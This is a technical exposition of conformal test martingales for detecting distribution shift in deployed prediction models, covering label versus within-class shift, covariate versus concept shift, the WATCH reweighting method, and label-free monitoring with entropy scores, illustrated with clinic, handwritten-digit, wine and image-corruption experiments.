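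The tie-breaking numbers add a lot of noise. Vovk ran a martingale designed for this change 1,000 times on the same 10,000 labels, with new random numbers each time, and the upper quartile of the final wealth was about 1,000 times the lower quartile. Averaging the wealth over many runs removes most of the noise, but the average is no longer guaranteed to be a martingale. In one simulation with exchangeable labels, he selected the streams in which the average over 1,000 runs was at least 1 after four labels. In those streams, the mean increase at the fifth label was 0.45%, whereas a martingale's expected change would be zero.

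A label-only martingale can also grow when no frequency has changed. Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2022), in *Conformal testing*, simulated sequences in which each label equals the previous one with probability 0.9, so that zeros and ones are equally common throughout. The Simple Jumper did poorly on these sequences, but a simple strategy based on the previous p-value works. It multiplies its wealth by 1.8 if the new p-value is in the same half of [0, 1] as the previous one, and by 0.2 otherwise. A more careful version practically matched the benchmark, at about 10¹⁶⁶⁰ after 10,000 labels.

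An alarm from a label-only martingale is evidence that the order of the labels matters, which covers more than label shift in the usual sense. A martingale that bets using previous p-values could grow large on an English text even though the language has not changed. It could also grow large at a clinic if whole families come in together with the same disease.

### Multiplying the two wealths

A gambler cannot simply multiply what she earns on signed and absolute residuals, but she can multiply her within-class and label-only wealths. Vovk proves that if the data are exchangeable, the sequence

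label-only p₁, within-class p₁, label-only p₂, within-class p₂, …

consists of independent uniform numbers. Each stream must use its own random numbers θ, and the score behind the within-class p-values must be a score function in the usual sense, so that reordering the data merely reorders the scores.

His argument goes backward in time. Suppose the first N observations are in a bag and someone draws them out at random to fill the positions from N down to 1. Say the bag holds three images of the digit 7 and two of the digit 1, and 7 has the higher label score.

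1. The last observation is equally likely to be any of the five images. It is a 7 with probability 3/5, and its label-only p-value then lies at random between 0.4 and 1. Otherwise the p-value lies between 0 and 0.4. Overall it is uniform.
2. Now we learn that the last label is 7. The last image is still equally likely to be any of the three 7s, so its rank among them is random and its within-class p-value is uniform, whatever the label-only p-value was.
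3. Now we learn which 7 it was. The other four images are still in random order, so the same reasoning applies to them.

Each p-value is therefore uniform given all the p-values that the argument has already covered, so the p-values are all independent. A gambler can bet on both streams, and the product of the two wealths is also a valid martingale. The logarithm of this product is the sum of the evidence from the labels and the evidence from within the classes. The theorem covers only bets that depend on the p-values alone.

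The table shows what the separation can gain in the clinic example. It gives the best growth rates, in nats per patient, for the epidemic that raises the share of flu from 20% to 50%, for the new strain that lowers the fever rate in flu from 80% to 40%, and for both together.

| Change | Fever, all patients ranked together | Fever, ranked within each disease | Same, with bets that depend on the disease | Labels only |
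|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | 0.105 | 0 | 0 | 0.223 |
| New strain | 0.019 | 0.018 | 0.076 | 0 |
| Both | 0.0003 | 0.105 | 0.191 | 0.223 |

When both changes happen at once, the share of patients with a fever rises only from 24% to 25%, because the epidemic adds feverish patients while the strain makes fever rarer. An ordinary martingale that uses fever as its score would need about 11,000 patients to reach a wealth of 20. The product of the within-class and label-only wealths grows at 0.105 + 0.223 = 0.328 nats per patient, so it reaches 20 after about nine patients.

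The product can be large without showing which kind of shift occurred. If it reaches 20 because one wealth is 5 and the other 4, exchangeability is in doubt, but neither wealth is strong evidence by itself. To identify the kind of shift, a user has to set a separate threshold for each wealth. Betting on a stream that has not changed also lowers the product.

### The USPS digits

The US Postal Service (USPS) dataset contains 9,298 images of handwritten digits, each 16 × 16 pixels and labelled from 0 to 9. The first 7,291 images were originally a training set and the other 2,007 a test set. Conformal martingales first gave evidence against exchangeability on this dataset. The digit a writer has in mind causes the image, so the dataset is a natural case for separating label shift from within-class shift.

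Vovk published a first version of the experiment in December 2020. The score was the distance to the nearest image of a different digit, divided by the distance to the nearest image of the same digit. The ordinary martingale ended above 10¹⁸. The within-class martingale reached only about 10¹⁰ and started rising only when the images from the original test set arrived. The label-only martingale ended even higher than the ordinary one, and Vovk concluded that label shift alone could explain the evidence against exchangeability.

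When Vovk squared the distance to the same digit in the score, the within-class martingale did much better on the test images and the label-only martingale did worse. Dropping the distance to other digits had the same effects, but larger. He does not explain why. One possible reason is that both distances would grow if the later images were, for example, noisier and so farther from every earlier image. Their ratio would then hide much of the change.

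The theorem allows the two martingales to use different scores, so Vovk multiplied the label-only wealth from the ratio by the within-class wealth from the same-digit distance and got 5.16 × 10⁴³. He chose this combination after seeing the results, but he tried only a handful of scores, and correcting for the choice would lower the product by at most one or two orders of magnitude.

A more serious objection is that Vovk used the same random seed for both streams, whereas the theorem requires independent random numbers. He acknowledged this and argued that the effect was small. One can check this for straight-line bets, where sharing θ between the streams makes the product of the two factors at observation n average at most 1 + 1/(12n) instead of 1. Over 9,298 observations, the average final wealth under exchangeability could then be as high as about 2.2 instead of 1, which is negligible next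 to 10⁴³.

The revised version of April 2021 set the seed only once, so the streams had independent random numbers. Vovk also changed the score to the distance to the nearest other image of any digit. He replaced the betting strategy, which had bet only on low p-values, with a Simple Jumper that bets on both high and low ones and moves money between accounts much faster than usual.

| Martingale | December 2020 | April 2021 |
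|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Above 10¹⁸ | Below the within-class one |
| Within-class | About 10¹⁰ | About 10⁵⁵ |
| Label-only | Above the ordinary one | Somewhat below the ordinary one |
| Product | 5.16 × 10⁴³, with the best mix of scores | Above 10⁹³ |

The 2020 column gives the results for the ratio score, except in the last row. The revised paper repeats none of the 2020 figures. In the 2021 column, the label-only martingale must have reached roughly 10³⁸, since the product is above 10⁹³ and the within-class factor is about 10⁵⁵.

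In 2020 most of the evidence seemed to come from the labels, and in 2021 most of it came from within the classes, although the digits were the same. The decomposition exactly splits the evidence obtained with a particular score and bet, but it doesn't measure how much the labels or the images really changed. Both versions give evidence of both kinds of change. The totals differ hugely for more than one reason, since the score and the betting strategy both changed. Vovk also admits that he chose the speed of the Simple Jumper because it worked well on these digits.

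The faster strategy loses wealth quickly when nothing has changed. On simulated exchangeable streams of 1,000 observations, the median final wealth was about 0.0005 for both the within-class and the label-only martingales. Their product would typically lose between six and seven orders of magnitude per thousand observations. On the shuffled USPS digits, all four martingales declined steadily.

### Grouping by other features

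Vovk points out that the groups can come from any function of the observation that has finitely many values, such as the patient's sex, and not only from the labels that a model predicts. A martingale that groups patients by sex responds to changes within each sex but not to a change in the proportion of men and women, which a second martingale can test. The groups can also be weekdays. If a clinic sees older patients on Mondays, an ordinary martingale would raise an alarm every week, but one that compares Mondays only with other Mondays would not.

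The general name for this is Mondrian conformal prediction. According to the review *Conformal Prediction* (2020), the function that assigns observations to categories is called a Mondrian taxonomy after the Dutch painter Piet Mondrian, whose best-known paintings divide the canvas into rectangles.

*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) also lets the category depend on the training set. The groups can therefore be the classes that a frozen classifier predicts, so examples can be grouped before their true labels are known. An input with continuous values, such as body temperature, must first be divided into ranges, and a change in the inputs can still be visible within a range.

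### Rare classes

Each class has its own reference set, which is small if the class is rare. The first p-value in each class is pure noise, so with ten digits the gambler learns nothing from ten observations. With 1,000 equally common classes, each class has only about ten members after 10,000 observations, so the ranks are coarse. Prinster and colleagues note that earlier work on martingales for concept shift covered only classification with a limited number of classes.

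Suppose 1% of the clinic's patients have Covid-19, and a new variant raises the mean score of the Covid patients by one standard deviation. Each new Covid patient provides 0.5 nats of evidence, so a gambler who looks at the label before betting needs about six of them, or about 600 patients in all, to grow her capital from 1 to 20. If she bets on the p-values without the labels, the few unusual ones are mixed with uniform ones from other patients. Her best growth rate falls to about 0.00009 nats per patient, and she needs about 35,000 patients.

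Waiting does not always help, because data from after the change add no information about the old distribution. If only five Covid patients came before the new variant, the average logarithm of a within-class martingale can never exceed five times KL(before‖after). Here that limit is 2.5 nats, which corresponds to a wealth of about 12. With a threshold of 20, the alarm would probably never sound, however many patients with the new variant arrived.

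*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) makes the same point about medical AI in general. It suggests testing for label shift first and, if there is none, testing the inputs and labels jointly. Any change the joint test detects must then be concept shift. This sequence can't separate the two shifts when they happen together, but testing each class separately can if every class has enough labeled cases.

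The clinic can enlarge the reference set by starting the stream with archived Covid cases, provided they are comparable with the current ones. It could also merge rare diseases, such as Covid and flu, into one larger group, but a change in their proportions will then look like a change in symptoms. If Covid causes higher scores than flu and becomes more common, the within-class martingale will grow even though the symptoms of each disease have stayed the same.

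## Changes in the inputs and changes in how labels depend on them

A disease causes its symptoms, so a clinic can ask whether the symptoms of each disease have changed. In many other prediction problems, the inputs come before the label. A wine has its chemical composition before anyone rates it, and a patient has an age and a medical history before the operation for which a hospital wants to predict recovery time. For these problems, the useful distinction is between covariate shift, a change in which inputs occur, and concept shift, a change in the labels that go with given inputs. A model that predicts well for every kind of patient needs no correction when the mix of patients changes. After a concept shift, its predictions are usually inaccurate, and the hospital needs new data to retrain it.

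### Three scores and three situations

Suppose the hospital's model predicts how many days a patient needs to recover. The table shows when the distribution of each of three scores changes, which must happen for a conformal martingale to detect the shift.

| Score | Covariate shift | Concept shift | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs only (distance from x to the nearest training input) | Usually moves, but not if the inputs move between equally dense regions | Never moves | Same as for covariate shift alone |
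| Residual, y − ŷ | Moves only if the model's errors differ between inputs | Moves, unless changes for different inputs cancel | Usually moves, but the two effects can cancel |
| Joint (distance from the pair (x, y) to the nearest training pair) | Usually moves, for the same reason as the first score | Moves if the new labels land where training pairs are rarer or more common, but weakly if there are many inputs | Usually moves |

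The first row follows from the definitions. The score depends only on x, so its distribution depends only on P(X), which a pure concept shift does not change.

The effect of a covariate shift on the residual is harder to predict because it depends on the quality of the model. As with the Gaussian forecaster, no covariate shift can change the residual's distribution if the model is right on average for every patient and the noise has the same distribution for everyone.

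Now suppose the noise is normal with a standard deviation of one day, but patients over 70 take a day longer to recover than the model predicts. They make up 20% of patients at first and 50% later. Recovery depends on age as before, but the mean residual rises from 0.2 to 0.5 days. A gambler who bets ideally on the residuals gains about 0.040 nats per patient, so she needs about 75 patients to reach a wealth of 20. If she instead bets on whether each patient is over 70, she gains 0.223 nats per patient and needs about 13.

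A concept shift that makes every patient recover a day later moves the mean residual by one standard deviation, and the gambler needs about six patients to detect it. But the effects of some concept shifts on the residuals cancel out. Suppose the model predicts a day too many for men and a day too few for women, and there are equal numbers of each. If a new treatment reverses the two errors, the histogram of the residuals stays the same.

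Cancellation is more likely to be a practical problem when both kinds of shift occur. Say the share of patients over 70 rises from 20% to 50%, and at the same time better care cuts their extra recovery time from a day to 0.4 days. The mean residual is 0.2 days before and after. The only visible change is a slightly narrower spread, which gives the gambler about 0.003 nats of evidence per patient, so detecting the shift takes about 900 patients.

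The joint score can detect both kinds of shift, but the label affects it less when there are many inputs. Suppose a wine differs from its nearest neighbor by 0.5 standard deviations in its rating and in its one chemical measurement, so the distance between them is 0.71. If a concept shift increases the difference in rating to 1.5, the distance rises to 1.58. With eleven measurements that each differ by 0.5, the same shift raises the distance only from 1.73 to 2.24. An alarm from a joint score also doesn't show whether the inputs or the labels caused it.

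### Red wines after white wines

Vovk and colleagues compared scores of the first two kinds on real wine data. They set aside 1,599 of the 4,898 white wines for testing and split the rest into three parts. For each part, they trained a model on the other two parts and ran it on a stream that began with that part and continued with either the white test wines or the 1,599 red wines.

The better models had a mean absolute error of about 0.45 rating points on the white wines, and every model did worse on the red wines. When the score was the signed residual of a random forest, all three martingales reached about 10⁷⁰ on the red wines and declined on the white wines.

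To measure detection speed, they trained models on 1,000 white wines and ran the martingales on another 1,000 white wines followed by 1,000 red ones. They did this in 1,000 random repetitions. The table gives the median number of red wines before the wealth passed 100, with the range of the middle half of the runs in parentheses.

| Model | Signed residual | Absolute residual |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 55 (44–72) | 88 (62–143) |
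| Random forest | 70 (56–87) | 222 (131–538) |
| Nearest neighbor | 92 (69–138) | 192 (114–416) |
| Support vector regression | 156 (100–294) | 720 (300–never) |

With support vector regression and the absolute residual, at least a quarter of the runs ended without an alarm. Another score was the share of the random forest's 100 trees whose predictions were no higher than the true rating. With this score, it took a median of 199 red wines to raise an alarm, not much better than with the absolute residual.

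The fastest score was the distance from a wine's measurements to those of the nearest training wine, which uses no labels or predictions. Detection took a median of 29 red wines, and half of the runs took between 26 and 32. So the inputs changed a great deal, as expected between red and white wine.

Vovk and colleagues point out that their residual martingales worked best where the shift hurt accuracy most. The neural network's accuracy suffered most on red wines, and its martingales grew fastest. They also accept that a residual score will miss a covariate shift if the model still predicts well, because such a model doesn't need retraining. The distance score raises an alarm earlier, but also does so when the predictions are still good.

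It is unclear from the results whether there was any concept shift. Tasters may score wines with the same chemistry differently when they are red, or one relation between chemistry and quality may hold for all wines and the models had learned it only for the range of measurements found in white ones. Either would make the residuals grow without affecting the distance score.

### Why concept shift is hard to isolate

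To detect within-class shift, the test ranked each score only among observations with the same label. To detect changes in how labels depend on inputs, it can similarly rank each label only among observations with the same inputs. This works just as well if the only input is whether a patient has a fever. The gambler compares feverish patients only with other feverish patients, so an increase in the share of patients with fever cannot make her wealth grow except by chance.

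With more inputs, the groups become too small. Twenty yes-or-no symptoms give over a million possible groups. If an input is continuous, like body weight, and measured precisely enough, no two patients match, so every group has one member and every p-value is pure noise. Grouping patients by weight range brings back the problem that the distribution of weights can shift within a range.

Other methods have the same problem unless they make assumptions. Under a pure covariate shift, the label is independent of time given the inputs. For example, someone who knows a patient's age and history learns nothing more about the recovery time from the date. Testing for concept shift therefore means testing for conditional independence. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that when the variable held fixed is continuous,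 a valid test of conditional independence has no power against any alternative. If a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time under every distribution with conditional independence, it also detects any dependence at most 5% of the time.

Their theorem treats all the variables as random, whereas the times in a monitored stream are fixed, but a simple construction shows why the difficulty carries over. It starts with any concept shift, such as one after which similar patients need an extra day to recover. It then alters the far decimals of each patient's recorded weight so that they contain the recovery time, in a code that changes with the preceding decimals. The recovery time is now the same function of the recorded weight before and after the change. Only the distribution of the recorded weights has changed, so the altered stream shows a pure covariate shift, on which a valid test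 must not raise an alarm.

The altered stream differs from the original one only in decimals that look random to anyone who doesn't know the code. A valid test has to allow for every possible code, so it cannot raise an alarm much more often on the original stream, where the concept shift is real, than on the altered one.

Nobody expects a patient's weight to contain such a code, but the construction shows that a test of concept shift has to assume something that rules such codes out, for example that patients with nearly equal weights have nearly equal prospects. Shah and Peters conclude that researchers should design tests so that users can easily judge whether a test suits their problem.

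For two numerical variables, their own test predicts each one from the variable held fixed and checks whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. For the hospital, this would mean predicting both the recovery time and the date from the patient's inputs. If patients who come later than predicted also recover more slowly than predicted, the relation between inputs and recovery time has probably changed. The test's reliability depends on how accurate both predictions are.

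### Reweighting the reference scores

WATCH, the monitoring system of Prinster and colleagues, makes a different assumption, which is that a computer can estimate how the inputs have shifted. If older patients have become 2.5 times as common, each older patient in the reference set should count 2.5 times. The new scores then have the right standard of comparison, and what remains unusual about them is a candidate for concept shift. The procedure has five steps:

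1. Start an ordinary conformal martingale on the model's scores, such as the absolute residuals. Next to it, run a second martingale whose score uses only the inputs.
2. When the second martingale passes a chosen threshold, freeze the reference set of the first one.
3. Train a classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones, and keep updating it as observations arrive. If it sees as many old inputs as new ones and gives a certain input a 75% chance of being new, that input has become about three times as common. This number is the estimated density ratio ŵ(x).
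4. For each new observation, compute a weighted p-value. Each reference observation counts in proportion to its ŵ, and so does the new one.
5. Bet on the weighted p-values as usual.

With normalized weights w₁, …, w_n, where n is the newest observation, the weighted p-value is

p_n = Σ w_i · [ 1 if s_i < s_n ] + θ_n · Σ w_i · [ 1 if s_i = s_n ]

Prinster and colleagues count from the top instead. Equal weights give back the ordinary conformal p-value.

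For example, suppose the reference set has three young patients with errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 days and one old patient with an error of 0.9 days. Old patients used to be a quarter of all patients and are now half, so each old patient has weight 0.5/0.25 = 2 and each young one has weight 0.5/0.75 = 2/3. The next patient is old and has an error of 0.7 days, and θ is 0.5. The ordinary p-value is (3 + 0.5)/5 = 0.7, which looks rather high. The three young patients have a total weight of 2, and the old patient and the new one each have weight 2. The weighted p-value is therefore (2 + 0.5 × 2)/6 = 0.5, so the error is unremarkable for the new mix of patients.

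### What an alarm from WATCH means

The null hypothesis for the weighted martingale has three parts:

- Up to the time when the weighting starts, the observations are independent draws from one distribution.
- From then on, they are independent draws in which labels depend on inputs as before, and the inputs have a density equal to ŵ(x) times the old one.
- The scores in the reference set have exactly the distribution that they would have in an infinitely large set.

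An alarm is evidence that at least one of the test's assumptions is false. Prinster and colleagues describe the two main possibilities, a change in P(Y given X) or an error in the estimated density ratio. The martingale alone cannot distinguish them.

The effect of a wrong ratio depends on the model. In the hospital example, suppose half the patients are now over 70 but the classifier's weights correspond to 40%. The weighted martingale can then grow at 0.004 nats per patient, a tenth of the rate without weighting, and would take over 700 patients to reach a wealth of 20. If the model were correct and the noise the same for all patients, even a badly wrong ratio would do no harm, because the residuals would have the same distribution however the patients were weighted.

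The third part of the hypothesis compensates for an approximation in the weights. Computing them exactly would require considering every way of choosing which observations came from after the shift, and the number of ways grows too fast for this to be feasible. WATCH uses only exchanges between the newest observation and the reference set. All the p-values then share one fixed reference set, which can cause false alarms. Drawing a new reference set for each observation would solve this but take far more data.

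The first part is also only approximately true. The input martingale needs some observations to detect a shift, and those observations enter the reference set as if they came from before it. This should matter little in the medical spending experiment described below, because about a third of the 33,005 records were in the reference set from the start.

WATCH deliberately gives up the guarantee in one situation. If an input lies far outside the old range, its weight is much larger than the others, and the p-value is mostly the random number θ. The martingale then could not detect the model's errors, however large they were. To avoid this, when the newest observation has so much weight that the prediction set would have to include every possible label, WATCH replaces θ with its most extreme value, which pushes the p-value to one end of its range. The wealth can then grow even if the density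 ratio is accurate and the relation between inputs and labels has not changed. Such an alarm warns that the old data contain too little information about the new inputs.

Prinster and colleagues also had to correct their general theorem. Until the fifth version of the paper, they claimed that weighted p-values with exact weights are independent for any distribution of the data. A counterexample with three binary observations refutes this. The first two are fair coin flips. If they agree, the third is another fair flip, and if they differ, the third equals the second. Each p-value is uniform, but the second helps predict the third. A gambler who bets on the third only when the second falls in a certain half of the interval gains 8.3% on average from those bets. The theorem now allows an observation to depend on which values came before it but not on their order. Independent observations meet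 this condition, so the correction does not affect the hypothesis above.

### The experiments with WATCH

Prinster and colleagues used a US survey of medical spending to create a harmless covariate shift. After 500 test observations, they began to sample mostly younger and more educated people, whose spending is easier to predict. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm, although the prediction intervals contained the true value more often than their target of 90%. The weighted martingale raised no alarm, and its intervals became narrower.

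The concept-shift experiments changed the labels in three datasets as a function of selected inputs. The table gives the average number of observations before an alarm, over 200 runs, for methods that all limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 1%. The last column gives results for a betting test by Podkopaev and Ramdas that tracks how often the prediction sets miss the true label.

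| Dataset | Weighted martingale | Ordinary martingale | Test of the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

Both martingales are three to five times as fast as the test of the miss rate, presumably because a p-value contains more information than whether a prediction set missed the label. The first two columns are nearly equal, as expected, because when only the labels change, the input martingale usually stays low, so the weighting never starts and the two methods are the same.

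The image experiments used photographs and handwritten digits with artificial corruption, such as changes in brightness. A corrupted picture of a cat still shows a cat, so this is covariate shift, and what matters is whether the model still predicts well. When most of the photographs were clean and the rest only mildly corrupted, the weighted martingale averaged 12.2 unnecessary alarms, compared with 34.3 for the ordinary one. On the digits, the averages were 7.3 and 25.4. The weighted martingale had slightly more missed alarms in both cases.

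With the strongest corruption of the images, the weighted martingale detected the shift faster, after 130 observations rather than 170. One likely reason is that its frozen reference set does not absorb corrupted images. However, in these experiments Prinster and colleagues mixed corrupted images into the clean validation data to improve the weights, so the old data also included some corrupted images.

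A poorly estimated density ratio can make the martingale raise an alarm even when there is no concept shift. In one simulation, the inputs changed in a way that a straight line could not separate, while the relation between inputs and labels stayed the same. When logistic regression estimated the ratio, the prediction intervals began to contain the true label too often and the martingale raised an alarm. When a small neural network estimated the ratio on the same data, coverage stayed on target and there was no alarm.

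### Naming the type of shift

WATCH uses its two martingales to diagnose the type of shift. If only the input martingale grows, the diagnosis is a covariate shift that the weights can handle. If both grow, it is an extreme covariate shift. If only the weighted martingale grows, it is a concept shift. In simulations of each kind of shift on the medical data, the average paths of the two martingales followed this pattern.

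The rule cannot report both shifts at once. If older patients become more common and a new treatment also changes their recovery, both martingales grow, and the rule attributes the change to the inputs alone. The rule can also misclassify an input shift as concept shift, depending on the input score. If the inputs move between regions where the old data were equally dense, the input martingale may stay low, and then the weighting never starts. A model that errs more on the inputs that have become common will then still raise an alarm.

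*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo and colleagues, 2024) also runs several martingales side by side, but it divides the problem differently and needs no labels. In its example, an aircraft taxiing along a runway uses camera images to estimate its distance from the centerline and its heading error. One martingale monitors the images and another monitors the model's estimates. If the camera degrades, the images should change but the estimates should not, and the remedy is a new camera. At a new airport, both should change, and the remedy is more training data.

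Their martingales are not conformal and instead use a neural network that learns to predict whether two samples come from the same distribution. The martingale's wealth is multiplied by 1.46 when the network is right and by 0.54 when it is wrong. The game is fair if the network does no better than chance, and the wealth grows in the long run if the network is right more than 62% of the time. Thirteen correct predictions in a row take the wealth from 1 past 100, the threshold for raising an alarm.

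In a flight simulator, Hindy and colleagues added noise to the images or switched to a new airport, and compared their method with conformal martingales that used nearest-neighbor scores. The average number of runs along the runway before an alarm, over 100 trials, was:

| Shift | Learned classifier | Conformal martingale |
|---|---|---|
| Camera noise | 14.9 | 38.1 |
| New airport | 21.7 | 62.8 |

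Both methods identified the right shift every time and raised no false alarms. An average of 14.9, where the minimum is 13, means that the network was almost never wrong about the noisy images. The comparison mostly reflects the difference between the scores, since a network trained on images can find differences that a distance between images obscures. A conformal martingale could also use a learned score, if the data used to train the score were kept out of the reference set.

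The diagnosis relies on knowing in advance which signals each fault affects. Noise that distorts the model's estimates would change both signals and look like a new airport. The second martingale monitors the model's estimates, not the true positions, so a pure concept shift would affect neither signal.

### Betting on the labels

Within-class ranking holds the label fixed and bets on the inputs, which suits problems where the label causes the inputs, as when a disease causes symptoms. When inputs cause labels, one can instead hold the model's score fixed and bet on the labels. *The Venn-ABERS Testing for Change-Point Detection* (Nouretdinov and Gammerman, 2023) does this for problems with two possible labels. A Venn–Abers predictor sorts the cases by score, fits a probability that never decreases as the score rises, and groups cases with the same fitted probability.

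The slides *Venn-ABERS Testing for Change Point Detection* (2023) describe a bet in which a gambler chooses a label, B, in advance. Suppose the newest case is in a group of ten that the model treats as similar, and four of the ten, counting the newest, have label B. She bets a quarter of her money on B, with a payout of 10/4 = 2.5 times the stake. If the newest case has label B, her money is multiplied by 0.75 + 0.25 × 2.5 = 1.375, and otherwise by 0.75. Under exchangeability the newest case is equally likely to be any of the ten, so the average multiplier is 0.4 × 1.375 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 1. She profits if B becomes more common among cases that the model treats as similar.

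A change in the inputs alone mostly changes how many cases fall in each group. If the cases within a group have the same probability of B, her average factor stays near 1, so the bet comes close to isolating concept shift. But if the score groups together cases with different probabilities of B, a shift towards one kind of case will change how often B occurs in the group, even without concept shift.

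The guarantee is weaker than for conformal martingales. Under exchangeability, the product of these factors has expected value 1 at any fixed time, but the factors need not be independent. The product is not a martingale in general, so Ville's inequality does not bound the probability that it ever becomes large.

Nouretdinov and Gammerman tested the method on records of absence from work, with 20 attributes per case, where the label was whether the person missed more than 3.5 hours. With a threshold of 50 and a restart after every alarm, they found seven change points. Six were toward more short absences than predicted, and one was toward more long ones. On a shuffled copy of the data they got one alarm, which must have been false. Nobody knows when the process really changed, so the seven change points can't be checked individually.

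One hypothesis is that Venn–Abers testing may do better than conformal testing when features cause labels. The evidence comes from one dataset, with no conformal martingale for comparison, so it can't settle the question. Nouretdinov (2025) later compared the two approaches in *Venn-Abers Testing of Exchangeability* and concluded that the efficiency of Venn–Abers testing is related to the type of causality in the data.

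## Testing inputs alone when labels arrive late or never

A hospital that predicts recovery times learns the true time only after the patient recovers. A bank may discover a fraudulent payment weeks after it went through, and nobody ever checks most of the pictures an image classifier sorts. The inputs are available at once, so a user can monitor them with a score that doesn't use the label.

No input-only test, conformal or not, can reliably detect a pure concept shift, whatever score it uses. Such a shift changes P(Y|X) but not P(X), so if the observations are independent, the inputs have the same joint distribution as they would without the shift. The test therefore raises an alarm only as often as it would raise a false one, which is at most 5% of the time if the user has set that limit.

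Suppose a new surgical technique makes every patient recover a day later, while the patients' ages and medical histories stay as they were. The model predicts the same recovery times with the same confidence, and an input-only test behaves as it would have without the change. More patients or a better model wouldn't help, because everything a model computes from an input is a function of that input. Amoukou and colleagues, whose work Han, Li and colleagues (2026) cite in *The Premise Is the Problem*, use a second model to estimate the first model's errors when there are no labels, but those estimates would also stay the same.

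An input-only test can detect a concept shift if the shift changes later inputs. For example, if patients who recover slowly come back for a second operation, a change in recovery times can change the mix of patients. An alarm shows that the mix has changed, but to conclude anything about recovery times, the hospital needs an assumption about how the two are connected.

### Scores that need no labels

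| Score | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | The highest probability that the classifier gives to any class | New inputs about which the classifier is equally confident, rightly or wrongly |
| Entropy | How evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the classes | A shift between classes that are equally easy to recognize |
| Distance in feature space | How far the network's internal representation of an input is from that of the nearest reference input | Any change that the network's representation discards |
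| Density | How probable the input is under a model of the old inputs | A move between regions that were equally dense |

The entropy of the predicted probabilities p₁, …, p_K is −Σ p_k ln p_k. With two classes, it is 0.33 nats for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.69 nats for an even split. Entropy and confidence usually rank inputs similarly, but entropy uses all the probabilities. With three classes, the predictions (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same confidence, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04 nats.

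Neither score shows whether the classifier is right. Hallberg Szabadváry replaced digits with letters on which the classifier was equally confident, so his martingale stayed flat although every prediction was wrong.

The distance in feature space depends on what the network learned to represent. If a network trained to find tumors represents scans from an old and a new machine in the same way, then neither the distance nor the network's predictions change when the hospital replaces the machine. But if the new machine also shows a sign of cancer that the network discards, you can't tell from the distance that the network should be using it. The distance measure can also discard information. Majumdar uses the cosine distance, which depends on the direction of the representation but not its length.

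Density and entropy can both miss a large label shift. Suppose the inputs of healthy and sick patients form two mirror-image clusters, and the two groups used to be equally common. Every point in one cluster then has the same density as its mirror image in the other, and a classifier fitted to these data is equally uncertain about both. If the share of sick patients rises from 50% to 90%, the distributions of the density and entropy scores stay the same, but the share of patients the classifier labels sick changes, so the predicted class is itself a useful score.

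### Label shift in the predicted classes

Consider a detector with a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1. It flags 90% of the people who have a disease and 10% of those who don't. At a prevalence π, it flags the share

0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.1 + 0.8π

If the prevalence rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the share of flagged people rises from 0.18 to 0.34, which we can observe without labels. With a score of 1 for flagged people and 0 for the others, the ideal growth rate is 0.073 nats per person, so the wealth goes from 1 to 20 in about 41 people. With the true labels as the score, this would take about 20 people.

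The factor 0.8 is the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates. If the two rates are equal, the detector flags the same share of people at every prevalence, and the martingale can't detect the shift. A poor detector with rates of 0.6 and 0.4 comes close to this. Its flagged share rises only from 0.42 to 0.46, and the ideal bet needs about 920 people.

If the two rates have stayed the same, solving the formula for the new prevalence gives (0.34 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.3. But the detector also flags 34% of people if the prevalence is still 0.1 and the false-positive rate has risen from 0.1 to 0.28. One therefore can't tell from the number of flagged people whether there is an epidemic or the detector has become worse.

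Even a shift known to be a label shift may be harmless. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulate two classes whose inputs overlap, with a classifier that is ideal when class 1 makes up 25% of the data. By their formula, its error rate is 12.7% at that share, 26.0% if the share rises to 75%, and 8.7% if it falls to 10%. An ideal bet on the predicted classes would detect the fall to 10% after about 105 observations, even though the classifier had become more accurate.

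### The entropy of a vision transformer

*Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, February 2026) tests an entropy score on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity. The score was computed from the class probabilities of a fixed vision transformer, a neural network for classifying images. The reference set held the entropies of 100, 500 or 4,000 clean photographs, and every photograph in the stream had the strongest level of corruption.

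Shaer and colleagues compared an ordinary conformal martingale with one that never adds new data to its reference set and reduces each bet's payoff to allow for errors in that set. The fixed-reference martingale was faster with 500 or more reference images, but not with 100.

Because of the allowance, the wealth grows only if the average p-value differs from 0.5 by more than a margin, which shrinks as the reference set grows. At the 90% confidence level that Shaer and colleagues use in their simulations, the margin is 0.12 for 100 reference images, 0.055 for 500 and 0.019 for 4,000. Corruptions that change the entropy only slightly can shift the average p-value by less than the margin.

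This happened with the "digital" corruptions, such as pixelation. With 100 reference images, 9 of the 150 fixed-reference runs and 4 of the 150 runs with the ordinary martingale raised no alarm in the full stream of 37,500 images. All 13 involved digital corruptions. Both martingales used straight-line bets, so they would also be slow to detect a corruption that made some images harder and others easier in equal measure.

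These corruptions do harm the predictions. In *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (2024), Bar, Shaer and Romano report that a vision transformer classified 51.65% of images correctly at the strongest level, averaged over the 15 kinds of corruption. But the experiment includes no harmless shifts, so it doesn't show how often an entropy monitor would raise an alarm when the model still predicts well.

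A stream corrupted from the first image is also an easy case. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, put up to 8,000 clean images before the corrupted ones. With 1,000 reference images and 8,000 clean ones, the martingale of Shaer and colleagues needed a median of 245 corrupted images to raise an alarm. A version by Liu and colleagues that restarts its betting at every step needed a median of 51. It detected 82% of the shifts within 100 images, and neither of the older martingales detected any that quickly. The digital corruptions were again the hardest for every method to detect.

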